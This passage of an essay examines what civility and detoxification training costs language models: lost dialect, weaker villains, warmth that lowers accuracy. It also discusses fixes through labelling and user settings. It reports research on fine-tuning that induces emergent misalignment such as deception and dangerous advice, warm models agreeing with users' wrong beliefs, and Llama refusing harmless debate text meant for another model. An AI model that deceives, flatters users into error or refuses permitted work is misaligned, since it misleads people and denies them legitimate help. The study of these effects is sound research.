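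The size of the side effects also depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

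$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

where r is how often the original model showed the behaviour and r′ is how often the fine-tuned one did. If the rate rises from 20 to 60 percent, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to size. The result for Qwen may have a technical cause, since the fine-tuning method could adjust only part of that model's unusual design.

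With differences this large, a developer can't predict from one experiment on one small version of Llama how profanity would affect another model. Domingues and colleagues offer a better way to find out, because they score abusive language separately from deception, dangerous advice and other behaviours. Models with the same overall score often differed a lot on individual behaviours. If a model trained to swear showed a rise only in abusive language, the training would have changed mainly its register, while a rise in deception or dangerous advice would mean that its conduct had changed too.

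### Letting users choose

One reply to these complaints is that a civil default harms nobody if people can change it. Some products allow this. OpenAI lets people customise ChatGPT's personality, and companies that build on a model can describe the tone they want in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions given to the model before the user's message.

Asking for the register works well for swearing. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama all swore when asked directly in the blog post, and GPT-4 wrote disrespectful political arguments for an experiment. Detoxification also seems to leave much of a model's capacity for rudeness in place, since Lee and colleagues could reactivate GPT-2's toxic neurons afterwards. Users mainly have to know that they can ask, and to name the register explicitly.

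Yi and colleagues told every model to stay strictly in character, but the models still played villains less well than paragons. The decline was almost the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or asked it to play the role.

A setting can restore a dialect only if the model can still write it well. Xu and colleagues prompted detoxified models in African American English, which is about as clear a request for the dialect as a user could make, and the models still went off topic. Much larger models were trained on far more text in the dialect and may have lost less of it, but offering the setting would not show whether they have.

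Choosing a tone can also have side effects. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, the loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent. But when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another. A user who picks a friendly personality from a menu probably doesn't expect the model to become worse at correcting mistakes.

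A model should refuse some requests whatever the setting, such as a request to write abuse and send it to a real person, because that person has not agreed to receive it. The same words in a play harm nobody, so the developer has to consider where the text is going as well as who asked for it. A model often can't tell where its text is going, which may be why Llama refused to write heavily toxic debates that would go only to another copy of Llama.

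### Losses that better labels would prevent

Some of these losses come from mistakes in the labels and others from the goal of civility itself. Better labels would solve the problem for a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", which Perspective gives a toxicity score of 0.95. A generator rewarded with one minus that score would earn only 0.05 for the sentence. If speakers of African American English labelled such sentences and only one in twenty objected, the score would fall to about 0.05 and the reward would rise to 0.95.

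Suppose a drill sergeant in a screenplay shouts "Move, you worthless maggots!" Almost every rater would call this uncivil, and even a perfect classifier would give it an incivility score close to 1 and a reward close to zero. More raters, or raters from other backgrounds, would not help, because the label is already correct.

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses in dialect and in writing about minorities to biased labels. New labels and additional harmless examples should therefore help with most of these losses, except where the rubric itself counts friendly swearing as uncivil.

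Any standard that lowers the reward for disrespect will make angry protest, insult comedy and realistic simulations of online arguments harder to write. Applying the standard carefully won't prevent most of this loss, and the only remedy is to limit where it applies. A developer could leave fiction and quoted speech out of the civility reward, or tag uncivil text during pretraining so that the model learns when to use it.

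Better incivility labels would probably do little to help models play scheming villains like Joffrey, or to stop warm models from making errors such as agreeing that the capital of France is London. Models seem to play villains poorly because they are trained against deception and harm, and the warm models learned from rewritten replies, not from incivility labels.

For a case like a screenplay sergeant who shouts at recruits, it might help to ask raters both whether a text is disrespectful and whether its setting calls for disrespect. The second question would restore the word "unnecessarily" from the definition by Coe, Kenski and Rains, which their categories leave out. Raters would need to see the scene or conversation to answer it, so labelling would take longer and cost more. Nearly all of them would probably accept the sergeant's shouting, and few would want the same line in an answer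 about taxes. They would disagree much more about political anger than about screenplays.
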